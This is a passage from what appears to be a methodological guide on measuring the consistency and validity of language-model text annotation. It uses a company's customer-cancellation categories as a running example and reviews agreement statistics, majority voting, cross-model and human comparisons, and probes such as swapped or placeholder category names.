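Bootstrapping is more flexible and also works for alpha. A program draws 200 messages at random from the company's 200, allowing repeats and keeping each message's labels with it, then recalculates the score. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. However, bootstrapping can't make up for having few examples of a rare category. If the original sample has only five cases of life change, every life change case in the redrawn samples comes from those five.

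An overall score can also hide a label that the model applies inconsistently. Menzner and Leidner show that, with Hamming distance, the overall score is an average of the scores for single labels, each weighted by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the share of cases with that label. A label that applies to half the messages has a weight of 0.5, and one that applies to 5% has a weight of 0.095. The model could apply the life change label with no consistency at all, and the company's overall score would barely change.

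So the company should report every category separately. A simple measure is the chance that, when one run uses a label, the other does too. If both runs use the label on $a$ messages and only one run uses it on $b$ messages, this chance is $2a/(2a+b)$. It is 80/110, or 0.73, for "yes" in the first table and 0 for "no" in the second, where it shows the failure more clearly than kappa does.

Listing which labels replace which also helps locate the problem. If most of the changes are between price and declining value, the exclusion rule between those two needs revising, and the rest of the framework may be sound. If messages move between all the categories, the problem is more likely to be the model or the whole set of definitions.

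### What the usual thresholds are worth

Following Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, researchers often treat 0.80 as the minimum for good agreement and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. In another popular scale, published in 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch labeled 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though they called these divisions arbitrary.

Artstein and Poesio doubt that any single cutoff suits every purpose. The metaphor researchers agree and prefer 0.7 as a goal for complex judgements about meaning, which their own score of 0.77 meets. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) lists among alpha's main limitations that the acceptable level varies greatly with the task and the distance function.

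These thresholds are also hard to apply to repeated runs because they come from work with separate people, each of whom had to learn the categories from the codebook. If two people reach 0.80, much of their agreement probably comes from the written definitions. Two runs of one model share everything the model learned in training, including any meaning of "friction" that is not in the codebook, so they should agree much more easily. A score of 0.80 is therefore less impressive for repeated runs than for people, and a score of 0.50 is more worrying.

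Starting from what the company will do with the labels is more useful. In the first table, both runs put 55 customers under price, so the chart of cancellations would look the same even though 30 of the 100 customers got a different label in the second run. That might be tolerable if the company only wants the chart. But if it plans to send a discount to everyone who left over price, 15 people would get the offer only if it used the labels from the first run, and another 15 only if it used those from the second.

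### How well models agree with themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier provide some of the most direct evidence. They gave three open-weight models the same judging tasks three times, with the same prompt and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. Another was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie.

| Model | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations |
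|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even the best model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Adding worked examples to the prompt, or asking the model to reason step by step, didn't help on the summaries. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that 12 models, three of them trained specifically as judges, also rated the same answer differently when the random seed changed.

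These models are well behind current ones, and the newer ones in the table did better, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Part of the inconsistency may also come from the tasks. People comparing the same conversations reached an alpha of only 0.48, and Haldar and Hockenmaier wonder whether some of the qualities they asked about are well defined. The test is meant to detect poorly defined categories in an invented framework, but a low score alone can't distinguish a vague category from an erratic model. For comparison, the company could run the same model on an established codebook, with cases of similar length and difficulty.

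In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) had a model sort replies from emotional support conversations into ten functions, such as comforting or problem solving. The same model then labeled 40 of the replies again without seeing its earlier labels, and gave the same label to 29 of them (kappa 0.66). GPT-5.5, given the same codebook, matched the first set of labels slightly more often, on 32 of the 40 (kappa 0.75).

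The two results differ by only three replies, and the margin of error on a kappa of 0.66 from 40 cases is about 0.17, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, more than a quarter of the labels changed even though the task stayed the same. When the researchers merged the ten functions into three broad groups, the model's agreement with itself rose from 72.5% to 80%, but kappa rose only to 0.70 because chance agreement is more likely with three groups than with ten. Merging categories is a legitimate fix, but the percentage overstates how much it helped.

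### Why a majority vote isn't a measurement

An obvious response to inconsistent labels is to run the model several times and keep the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) popularized this idea in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model work through each problem many times, with some randomness, and kept the most common final answer. With 40 attempts per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

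Self-consistency decoding, which samples several answers and takes the most common one, relies on the problem having a right answer. In a calculation, sound methods lead to the same number, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. When a message fits two definitions equally well, there is no right answer, and the vote selects whichever label the model slightly prefers.

Voting also makes agreement look better than it is. Suppose that a message could get either of two labels and the model picks the usual one 70% of the time. Two single runs will agree if both pick the usual label (0.49) or both pick the other (0.09), which is 58% of the time. If the company instead takes the majority of five runs and compares it with the majority of five new runs, the two will agree 73% of the time, because the usual label wins a five-run vote 83.7% of the time. With 25 runs in each vote, the majorities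 will agree about 97% of the time, even though the codebook is the same and the model still picks the usual label in only 70% of single runs.

Majority votes can still produce better labels. On the summaries task, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy against human labels from the single-run average of 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3, and from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Turning off the randomness made the answers perfectly repeatable but no more accurate. Accuracy was then 79.2% for Qwen 3 and 69.3% for DeepSeek-R1, slightly below the average single run, though the drop was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

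The company can therefore use majority labels for its chart, but it should calculate kappa or alpha from the individual runs. It should also keep the vote counts for each message, because a three-to-two vote and a five-to-zero vote can produce the same label, but only the split vote is a reason to review the definitions.

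## Comparing the model's labels with those of other models and people

Repeated runs of one model share any assumptions that aren't in the codebook, so labels from other coders are a better test of the codebook itself. The company could give its frozen codebook to two models from other developers and to two employees who had no part in writing it. All four would label the same messages without seeing one another's labels.

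### Eight models and 48 codebooks

Tamme and colleagues compared models' labels only with those of other models. They used 668 interviews that an AI interviewer conducted in one organisation, on six themes such as employee engagement and AI training. For each theme, eight models from five developers each read the same 15 interviews and wrote a codebook, for a total of 48 codebooks.

Each model then labelled all the interviews, cut into 13,166 pieces, three times with its own codebooks and three times with a shared set. The shared set came from Claude Opus 4.8, the model the researchers had picked as the reference before any model wrote anything, so Opus needed only one set of runs. There were 270 runs in total (6 themes × 3 runs × 15 pairings of a model with a codebook).

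When each model uses its own codebook, the results show how much would change if the organisation had picked a different model for the whole job. When the models share a codebook, they all have the same categories, so any disagreement comes from how they apply those categories.

The codebooks differed a good deal. For workload, one of the subjects in the teamwork interviews, Opus had five categories, including one for working hours and one for protected time and recovery. GPT-4.1 had three, and none was specifically about hours. The organisation couldn't have used GPT-4.1's codebook to count complaints about long hours separately, however consistently the model applied it.

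The table gives averages over the six themes. Alpha here measures agreement between three runs of the same model.

| Model | Categories in own codebook | Share of pieces labelled, own codebook | Alpha, own codebook | Alpha, shared codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | 0.837 | 0.838 |
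| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | 0.831 | 0.856 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | 0.804 | 0.819 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | 0.764 | 0.782 |

Labels from different models agreed less than labels from repeated runs of the same model. On the shared codebook, alpha between models averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.66 to 0.72 by theme, while alpha within a single model averaged 0.84. Subtracting alpha from 1 gives the disagreement as a share of what chance would produce, which is 0.31 between models and 0.16 within one. So roughly half of the disagreement between two models matches the inconsistency within a single model. The other half is a steady difference in how the models interpret the categories, which repeated runs of one model would not reveal.

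Models did not reliably apply their own categories more consistently than another model's. Five of the seven models other than Opus did slightly better with Opus's codebook than with their own. Across all seven, the differences ranged from 0.024 in favour of Opus's codebook to 0.018 in favour of the model's own. Writing a framework therefore doesn't seem to help a model understand it better.

This comparison is rough, because the codebooks differed in size and wording and each model's input identified which model had written the codebook. The differences are also small compared with the effect of changing how much a model reasons before answering. In a side test on 60 pieces, Gemini's alpha rose from 0.760 to 0.815 when the researchers reduced its reasoning.

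The share of pieces labelled matters because two blanks count as agreement. GPT-4.1 left 39% of the pieces blank with its own codebook, so part of its alpha comes from repeated blanks, where it either found that no category applied or skipped the piece. The company can check for this by recalculating alpha on only the messages that received a label in at least one run. More categories didn't reliably mean fewer blanks, since DeepSeek's 25 covered less of the material than Opus's 22.

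Tamme and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't show which codebook was best or which labels were right, because no person labelled any of the interviews. They also note that each model wrote only one codebook per theme, and a second attempt might have produced a different one. Agreement might also have been higher or lower with a shared codebook from another model.

### Why models may agree for the wrong reasons

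An alpha of 0.69 among eight models seems to support the shared codebooks fairly well, but less than the same alpha among independent raters would, because the models have learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement is expected, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would mislead people too. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different developers.

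Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. If there are $n$ judges and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\rho$, the answer is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

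Smaller models make different mistakes from leading ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But small models also make more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). These panels were choosing the better answer, which is a different task from sorting messages. Still, the company could reasonably include a smaller model in the test, even if it would never use one for the final labels, as long as the model is good enough to follow the codebook.

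Shared training may not be the only reason different models make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of automated judge made mostly the same confident errors. The suggested causes include shared training, unwritten conventions, and an overly literal reading of the rules, but the data couldn't distinguish among them.

Unwritten conventions are a particular risk for the company. Suppose a customer writes, "You've lost my playlists again." Any model might reasonably label this "friction", but employees who remember that the company denied losing customers' files last spring might label it "loss of trust". Adding more models would only make "friction" look more certain.

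### What people add

Comparing a model's labels with people's can reveal assumptions that models share, but people's labels can't be treated as the correct answers either. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had five models and three trained people label messages that educators had sent to an AI assistant. The codebook had 72 categories, and a message could have several. The average overlap in labels (the Jaccard index) was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a model and a person, while pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. When all five models gave a message the same label, people also gave it that label only 63% of the time. Of the labels that people assigned, 32% weren't assigned by any model.

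Although the models look worse than the people on those figures alone, an education expert had no real preference overall between people's labels and models' labels. Liu and colleagues showed the expert pairs of label sets for the same message without saying where they came from. Among the pairs where one set was a person's, the other was a model's, and the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's labels 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%.

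The expert did prefer one source for particular categories. When only one of the two label sets included "tiered scaffolding" (adapting a task to pupils of different abilities), the expert endorsed the label 86% of the time if it came from a person and 27% if it came from a model. For skills in English language arts, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' labels and 30% of the people's, even though the people had agreed with one another fairly well. This shows that people can share a mistaken reading too. All these percentages are rough, since they come from one expert and typically about 18 comparisons per category.

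*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found a much closer match between models and people. The three researchers took yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a speech in parliament used emotive language, and answered each one for 100 texts. Thirteen models did the same with identical codebooks. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and their alpha with every model except the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64.

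The different tasks may explain much of the contrast, since answering one yes-or-no question is far easier than applying 72 overlapping categories. The people in the study by Liu and colleagues had also discussed practice cases over three rounds, which may have given them shared understandings that the models lacked. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately avoided such discussion. The company's employees should also avoid discussing hard messages during the test, because doing so creates rules that aren't in the codebook.

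Nakamura and colleagues also found that models and people had trouble with the same texts. In the studies with better human agreement, models matched a given person on 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, and on 66% when they didn't. Specialists in the subject showed the same pattern on a small set of texts, agreeing 93% of the time on those that had divided the models least and 60% on those that had divided them most. A split among models is therefore a good sign that a message will divide people, and looking for splits is an easy way to choose messages for people to read. Agreement among models is less informative, as the 63% figure from the educators' messages shows.

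In *Conduct Under Pressure*, three people and six models labelled how chatbots had held firm or given in to a user in 50 conversations. The models agreed with each other more than the people did, with an alpha of 0.66 compared with 0.46. Two models also worked from the transcripts without seeing the author's codebook, and one arrived at 15 of the codebook's 17 categories and the other at all 17.

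The models were worse at predicting how often two readers would agree on each category. Three models ranked the 17 categories by expected agreement, and their ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the actual results, which is indistinguishable from zero. This can't prove that models lack the ability, because there were so few categories and the human labels varied so much. But it is a good reason to measure agreement between people instead of asking a model to predict it.

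The author then ruled on the disputed labels, which raised alpha among the people's labels from 0.46 to 0.79. The author acknowledges that the new figure mostly measures one person's consistency. The company needs rulings like these too, because somebody has to decide whether a lost playlist counts as friction or loss of trust. But it should report the agreement measured before the rulings.

Two people are much more useful than one. If a model disagrees with a single employee, the fault could lie with the model, the employee or the codebook. A second employee narrows it down:

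| Do the two people agree? | Do the models agree? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | With the people | No obvious fault, though everyone may share a mistake |
| Yes | Not with the people | The models' instructions, then the models |
| No | With one another | Assumptions that the models share, and rules that people apply differently |
| No | No | The definitions and the messages |

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

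*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) examines most of these possibilities for one disagreement. The categories were Beesetty's own, but the method also works for a model's.

The study began as an attempt to learn how models fail at mathematical word problems. Twelve models tried problems in eleven languages, giving 2,316 usable attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer was right and quoted any evidence it found for each kind of failure. The main kind was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", a model starts correctly and then makes an error that spreads through the later steps. A third category covered broken formatting, and a fourth covered all other failures.

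The classifier gave each wrong answer only one label, even if the answer showed evidence of several failures. It tested for collapse first and stopped at the first match. By this count, collapse was the most common failure in every model.

Of the wrong answers, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, nearly always both collapse and drift. When Beesetty tested for drift first, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, although the judge's evidence was the same each time. Beesetty withdrew the ranking and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of collapse, which doesn't depend on the order.

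To check the judge's labels, native speakers of the eleven languages reviewed 179 attempts. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but far less on whether the 142 answers they had marked wrong showed collapse (kappa 0.09). The judge and the speaker both labeled 38 of these answers as collapse, and neither labeled 34 that way. The judge alone labeled 56 as collapse, and the speaker alone labeled 14.

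Beesetty asked a second native speaker of each language to review the same 142 answers. On the 121 that the second readers didn't mark "unclear", the two readers agreed with each other at 0.66, but neither agreed with the judge at more than 0.10. The category was therefore clear enough for people to apply, and the problem was with the judge.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the same prompt as the judge, agreed with the judge at 0.33 on these answers but with the people at no more than 0.09. Comparing only the two models would have shown modest agreement, but not that both models' labels were far from the people's.

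The people and the judge turned out to have different instructions:

- The judge's definition covered parts of a problem that a model had "noticed or invented", while the people's covered only parts it had noticed.
- The judge had to look for evidence of every kind of failure, but the people answered a single yes-or-no question.
- Only the people had a worked example.
- The judge had an explicit instruction to grade against the reference answer.

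Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the human readers' instructions word for word. On the 106 answers that everyone gave a definite label, the model's kappa with the second reader rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the kappa between the two people. The kappa between the model's own labels under the two sets of instructions was only 0.20.

Most of the gap therefore came from the prompt. The experiment changed all four things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The people and the model also ended up with the same worked example, and they might agree less with a different example or none.

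The judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first readers, and much of the excess came from translation errors in the Bengali and Chinese versions of one problem. In the English text, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The reference answer counts all 702 puppies as spotted, giving 801 out of 900, or 89%. Both translations left out "with spots", so the correct answer to the translated problem was 99 out of 900, or 11%.

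All twelve models scored zero on these translations. The judge recorded a collapse in 27 of the 32 reviewed attempts, while one set of readers recorded one in 4 and the other in 8. One reader wrote, unprompted, that the problem hadn't mentioned spots. An automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation had missed the fault because no number had changed.

Without those two problems, the judge found collapse 1.17 times as often as the readers did, which is a much less worrying bias. But kappa rose only to 0.18, because the judge and the readers still found collapse largely in different answers.

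### Five causes to check, in order

A low score tempts people to blame the model, but *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that poor agreement often comes from ambiguous instructions, unclear boundaries or mistakes in the reference labels. Any of these can make a good coder look bad, so it makes sense to rule them out first. The tester should begin with the pair of categories that coders confuse most often, read the disputed messages, and check the causes in this order:

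1. Overlap between categories. The coders go back to the disputed messages and mark every category that fits. If two categories often fit the same message, the codebook needs a rule for choosing between them, or the tester can merge them or allow several labels. If software picks one label by testing the categories in order, the tester should also reverse the order and see whether the totals change. The direction of the disagreements can show which definitions to revise. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, had four models relabel 18 defects in a set of AI instructions. In all three disagreements, the panel had moved a defect into the category for internal contradictions, so the neighbouring definitions needed a clearer boundary with that one.

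2. Wording. Every coder should have the same instructions, word for word, including the examples and the form of the question. If agreement is still low, the coders explain their labels for the disputed messages, and the tester rewrites the definition at the point where their readings part. In one of the political science tasks, a revised codebook raised alpha among the three people from 0.27 to 0.64. Nakamura and colleagues credit clearer definitions and rules, although in the versions they print, the main addition is four example passages.

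3. Missing information. Coders may have seen different text, or text that isn't enough to decide on. In Beesetty's study, all four disagreements about whether an answer was correct involved cut-off transcripts. In two of them, the reader's copy had lost the final answer, which the judge could see in the full version. The company might have a message that says only "same problem as last month", which nobody can label without the earlier message. The repair is to give everyone the same context, or to add a label such as "can't tell" so that coders don't have to guess.

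4. Faulty cases. The tester groups the disagreements by language, source and date, then reads the original messages in any group that stands out. An export might have cut off the second half of every message from the phone app, for example. The tester should correct or remove such messages for all the coders and report how many there were. Disagreement alone isn't a good enough reason to remove a message, because deleting the hard ones would raise the score without improving the framework.

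5. A weak rater. If one coder still differs from everyone else, the tester can try that coder on easy messages or on an established codebook. Longer instructions don't always help a weak model. Two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the revised political science codebook. The weakness may also affect only some categories. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people applied a set of reasoning failures with a kappa of 0.906, but two model judges agreed on 90% of cases in one category and on none in another. The repair is to use a stronger model, give a person more practice, or have people label the categories that models can't handle.

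Some messages will remain ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a choice. If 60 of the company's 200 messages are clearly about price and another 20 could reasonably be read either way, then between 30% and 40% of customers left over price, depending on how many of the ambiguous messages are counted.

### Repairing the codebook and testing it again

A model can propose repairs, but it cannot determine which side of a boundary the company wants a message to fall on. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of involving people. Six models from different developers used an early codebook of 30 categories to label remarks from tutoring sessions. The researchers revised the codebook using the remarks on which the models disagreed most, then had the models apply each new version to 4,032 other remarks that two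 experts had labelled.

With the original codebook, the models' combined labels matched the experts' 53.4% of the time. After GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook alone, they matched 53.1% of the time. Having the experts check and edit the model's proposed wording hardly helped: the two versions produced this way scored 52.0% and 53.7%. The match rose to 64.9% when each expert labeled 60 disputed remarks and explained their choices, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook from their answers. This took each expert about three hours.

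The small amount of time this took is a little misleading, because the experts already knew the material well and estimated that they had each spent about 300 hours on the wider project. The study also measured success against the experts' own earlier labels, so it shows that the new codebook conveyed their judgement better, but not that their judgement was right. The lesson for the company is to ask employees to label specific messages and give reasons, not just to approve a model's edits.

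He and colleagues were right to test the revised codebooks on other remarks. Coders will tend to agree more on messages they disputed once, even if nothing changes, because some of the disputes were chance. If a model labels each message "price" 70% of the time and "declining value" the rest of the time, and a tester selects only the messages on which two runs disagreed, agreement on this set starts at zero. Two new runs with the same codebook would agree on about 58% of them. A tester who had edited the definitions in between could easily credit the edit for the increase.

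People can also remember cases they have labelled before. The three researchers who raised their alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 labelled the same 100 texts both times, so familiarity with the texts may account for some of the improvement.

The company should therefore freeze the revised codebook as a new version and have the same models and employees label the 100 messages it saved. Some employees should use the old codebook and others the new one, since people can't forget a rule they have read. Each model can use both versions in fresh sessions. If agreement rises on the disputed messages but not on the saved ones, the new rules resolve some past disagreements but do little to improve agreement on future messages.

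## Testing whether the model follows its definitions or only the category names

A model could do well on every test so far without using the definitions. "Price" and "friction" are ordinary words, and a model that sorts messages by their usual meanings will give consistent labels from run to run. Other models and the company's employees know the same words, so they will tend to agree with those labels too. The company could have got the same agreement from a list of the five category names alone.

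The difference matters when a codebook departs from ordinary usage, as in Halterman and Keith's example of two projects that define protests differently. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of the word will label an event the same way under both codebooks, so one project will get wrong counts with no sign of inconsistency. The company has a similar problem with the customer who has the unused app. Her message belongs under declining value but sounds like "price" because she complains about the fee.

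Halterman and Keith read the answers of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and found mistakes of this kind. The model labelled one news report "rally", a word in the report's first sentence, although the report clearly fitted the definition of a demonstration. A manifesto sentence in favour of more money for education got "welfare", with education as an alternative, although the welfare entry explicitly excludes education.

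### Five probes and one message

To find out what the labels depend on, the tester changes one thing in the prompt and has the model label the held-out messages again. Halterman and Keith used versions of all five changes below. The table shows how the model should label the message about the unused app after each change.

| Probe | Change | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | The prompt lists the category names without definitions or rules | Price or declining value, since nothing settles it |
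| Order | The entries appear in reverse | Declining value |
| Placeholders | A meaningless code replaces each name, with "K7" for declining value | K7 |
| Swapped names | Each definition gets another category's name, with "life change" for declining value | Life change |
| Exclusion rule | A new rule sends any message that mentions an elephant from declining value to "other" | Declining value, or "other" if she mentions an elephant |

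Halterman and Keith scored the placeholder, swapped-name and exclusion probes against human labels, which an invented framework usually lacks. The company can instead translate the codes and swapped names back to the original categories and compare the results with its normal runs. It also needs the agreement between normal runs as a baseline, because labels change even between identical runs. If two normal runs agree on 90% of messages and a run with the reversed codebook agrees with them on 89%, the codebook's order hardly matters, whereas a drop to 70% would mean it matters a good deal.

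### Names without definitions

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on classifying what one party did to another in news reports, using 15 categories such as "threaten", "protest" and "yield". The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The paper scored them by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

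Given only the category names, the models averaged 0.457. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and a fuller codebook with examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. The definitions helped most with distinctions that the names don't make clear. For example, the codebook counts announcing a hunger strike as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one after negotiations as yielding. When the researchers scored only whether a label indicated cooperation or conflict, the full codebook raised the score only slightly, from 0.893 to 0.914.

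Definitions don't always help. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, gave a larger model, Llama 3.3 (70B), the codebooks that Halterman and Keith had prepared. Using the full codebook instead of names alone raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.70 on political violence in Pakistan, but left it almost unchanged on protests in the United States (0.66 with names alone, 0.65 with the codebook). Halterman and Keith found that Mistral-7B scored lower on the violence reports with names and definitions (0.20) than with names alone (0.29). But both of those prompts lacked the usual reminder of how to answer, and removing that reminder from the full codebook cut the score from 0.53 to 0.42.

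If the company's labels barely change without the definitions, then probably either the definitions only spell out what the category names already mean, or they differ from ordinary usage and the model isn't using them. The first case is harmless if the company wants to count complaints about price in the ordinary sense, but the definitions then add little to the framework.

Boundary cases can separate these explanations because their labels depend on rules in the codebook. If the model labels the message from the customer with the unused app "price" when given only the category names, but "declining value" when given the full codebook, the codebook probably caused the change. If it chooses "declining value" both times, we can't tell from her message whether the rule works.

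### Reversing the order

In the study by He, Brandt and colleagues, reversing the entries in the full codebook changed 21.2% of the models' answers, and reversing them in the shorter codebook changed 25.5%. The models always chose their most probable answer, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625 because there were almost as many new mistakes as new correct answers. The company's totals could hide similar changes, so the company has to compare the labels message by message.

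Reordering the categories tests whether something other than the codebook's content affects the labels. It can't show whether a model relies on names, because each name moves with its definition. Halterman and Keith found that all four models they tested were sensitive to order, and they suspect that the models attend unevenly to long prompts. The company's codebook is short, so the effect may be smaller. If it isn't, the company can label each message under several random orders and flag the messages whose labels change.

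### Replacing the names with codes

Replacing the category names with codes removes their everyday meanings and leaves the definitions. The codes should be arbitrary, since "category 1" might suggest the most important reason for leaving. The tester also has to replace the names everywhere they appear, including the names of three other categories in the exclusions of the company's entry for price.

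He, Brandt and colleagues found that small models could do fairly well without meaningful names. The models' F1, this time weighted by category frequency, was 0.566 with the short definitions and 0.519 with the full codebook, but only 0.152 with examples and no full definitions. These scores may be slightly too high because some definitions still mentioned other categories by their original names, but the models could evidently use definitions when they had little else to rely on.

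*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) calculates the effect of each category's name by subtracting the category's F1 with a placeholder from its F1 with the real name. Llama 3.3's scores changed little on a codebook about politicians claiming credit for agreements. On the violence codebook, it did better on the "other" category with the real name. Tai and Li conclude that the name wasn't misleading the model. The name may also have supplied something the definition lacked, since the entry described "other" mainly by what it excluded.

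If accuracy drops only for the company's friction category when a placeholder replaces its name, that category's definition is the first thing to check. If accuracy drops for every category, the model may have trouble matching codes to entries. Halterman and Keith test this easily by giving the model a definition copied word for word from the codebook and asking for its label. Three of their four models did this well. If a model can't, its poor score with placeholders is only weak evidence about the framework.

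### Swapping the names

Swapped names set the everyday meanings against the definitions. The company might move its names around like this:

| Definition | New name |
|---|---|
| Price | Friction |
| Declining value | Life change |
| Friction | Loss of trust |
| Life change | Price |
| Loss of trust | Declining value |

The customer with the unused app should now get "life change". If the model answers "declining value", it has probably kept the original name. "Price" suggests that it matched her complaint about a fee to the everyday word. "Friction" is now the name for the price definition, so a model that gave this answer would have followed the new names but failed to apply the rule that excludes her from price.

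When He, Brandt and colleagues swapped the category names between definitions, F1 was between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on how they presented the codebook. In one example, North Korea threatened to shell a Christmas tree. The definition of a threat was now labeled "aid", but the model still answered "threaten".

These poor scores may partly reflect contradictions in the prompts. The researchers changed the name at the top of each entry but left the original names in the instructions and in parts of the definitions. The instructions still gave "Label: THREATEN" as a sample answer and told the model to label a protest that makes a request as "protest". A model that kept the old names was therefore following one part of the prompt while disobeying another. He, Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effect of this conflict from the effect of the names' familiar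 meanings. They also didn't test larger models.

Mishra and colleagues make the failures easier to interpret by recording which label the model chose instead. They gave every definition a different name and sorted the answers into four groups:

| Model and codebook | Followed the new names | Kept the original name | Chose another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
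| Mistral-7B, violence | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), protests | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), violence | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% | 0% |

The protest codebook has eight categories, so random guessing would match the new names 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than Mistral did. On the violence codebook, about two-thirds of Mistral's answers matched neither the new name nor the old one, so most of its errors did not come from keeping the familiar names. Llama followed the new names more often than Mistral, but it kept the original names about twice as often as it followed the new ones. Llama's figures are less precise because they come from 200 documents and one rearrangement, compared with 1,000 documents and ten rearrangements for Mistral. On a third codebook, with 49 categories of manifesto statements, Llama never followed the new names.

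### Why a model might refuse the new names

Mishra and colleagues also tested prompts that included labelled examples. When every definition had a new name but the examples kept the old ones, Mistral's F1 for the new names was about 0.02. When the examples used the new names too, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Much of this increase may come from copying the examples' labels, since the examples were the texts most similar to the one the model had to label. In a related test, on two of the three codebooks, simply giving each text the most common label among its examples produced most of the improvement that examples brought.

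Still, the result suggests that if the company changes a definition but leaves old examples in the prompt, the model may keep applying the old rule. Further training on old labels can have a similar effect. When Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on human labels, the models became more accurate with the normal codebook, but also 5 to 29 percentage points more likely to keep the original names after a swap. They hardly improved at using the new definitions.

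Even with no leftover names, a prompt that calls a threat "aid" looks like a mistake, and a conscientious assistant might correct it or ask about it. In one experiment in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions plainly contradicted the names, such as when "contradiction" was defined as a statement that must be true. A scoring program would probably count that refusal as a failure, even though it shows that the definition affected the model's response.

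A poor result with swapped names shows that the model can follow the names instead of the definitions when the two conflict, but not that it ignores definitions that fit their names. The placeholder probe tests that more fairly, because placeholders have no familiar meaning that could conflict with the definitions.

Swapping names can still show which words are risky to redefine. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes a test that gave familiar words temporary meanings, such as "doctor" for "forest". In most word groups, the more strongly the model associated a word with its familiar meaning, the more that meaning interfered. If the company's definition of "loss of trust" is far from the usual meaning, choosing a new name may work better than writing a longer definition.

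### Rules that the names can't supply

The exclusion probe uses a rule that no model could guess from a category's name. Halterman and Keith add a sentence to an entry saying that the category doesn't apply if the document discusses elephants. They then test every combination of normal and altered codebooks and documents. For the customer with the unused app, the correct labels would be:

| | Her original message | Her message plus "I like the elephant in your logo" |
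|---|---|---|
| Normal codebook | Declining value | Declining value |
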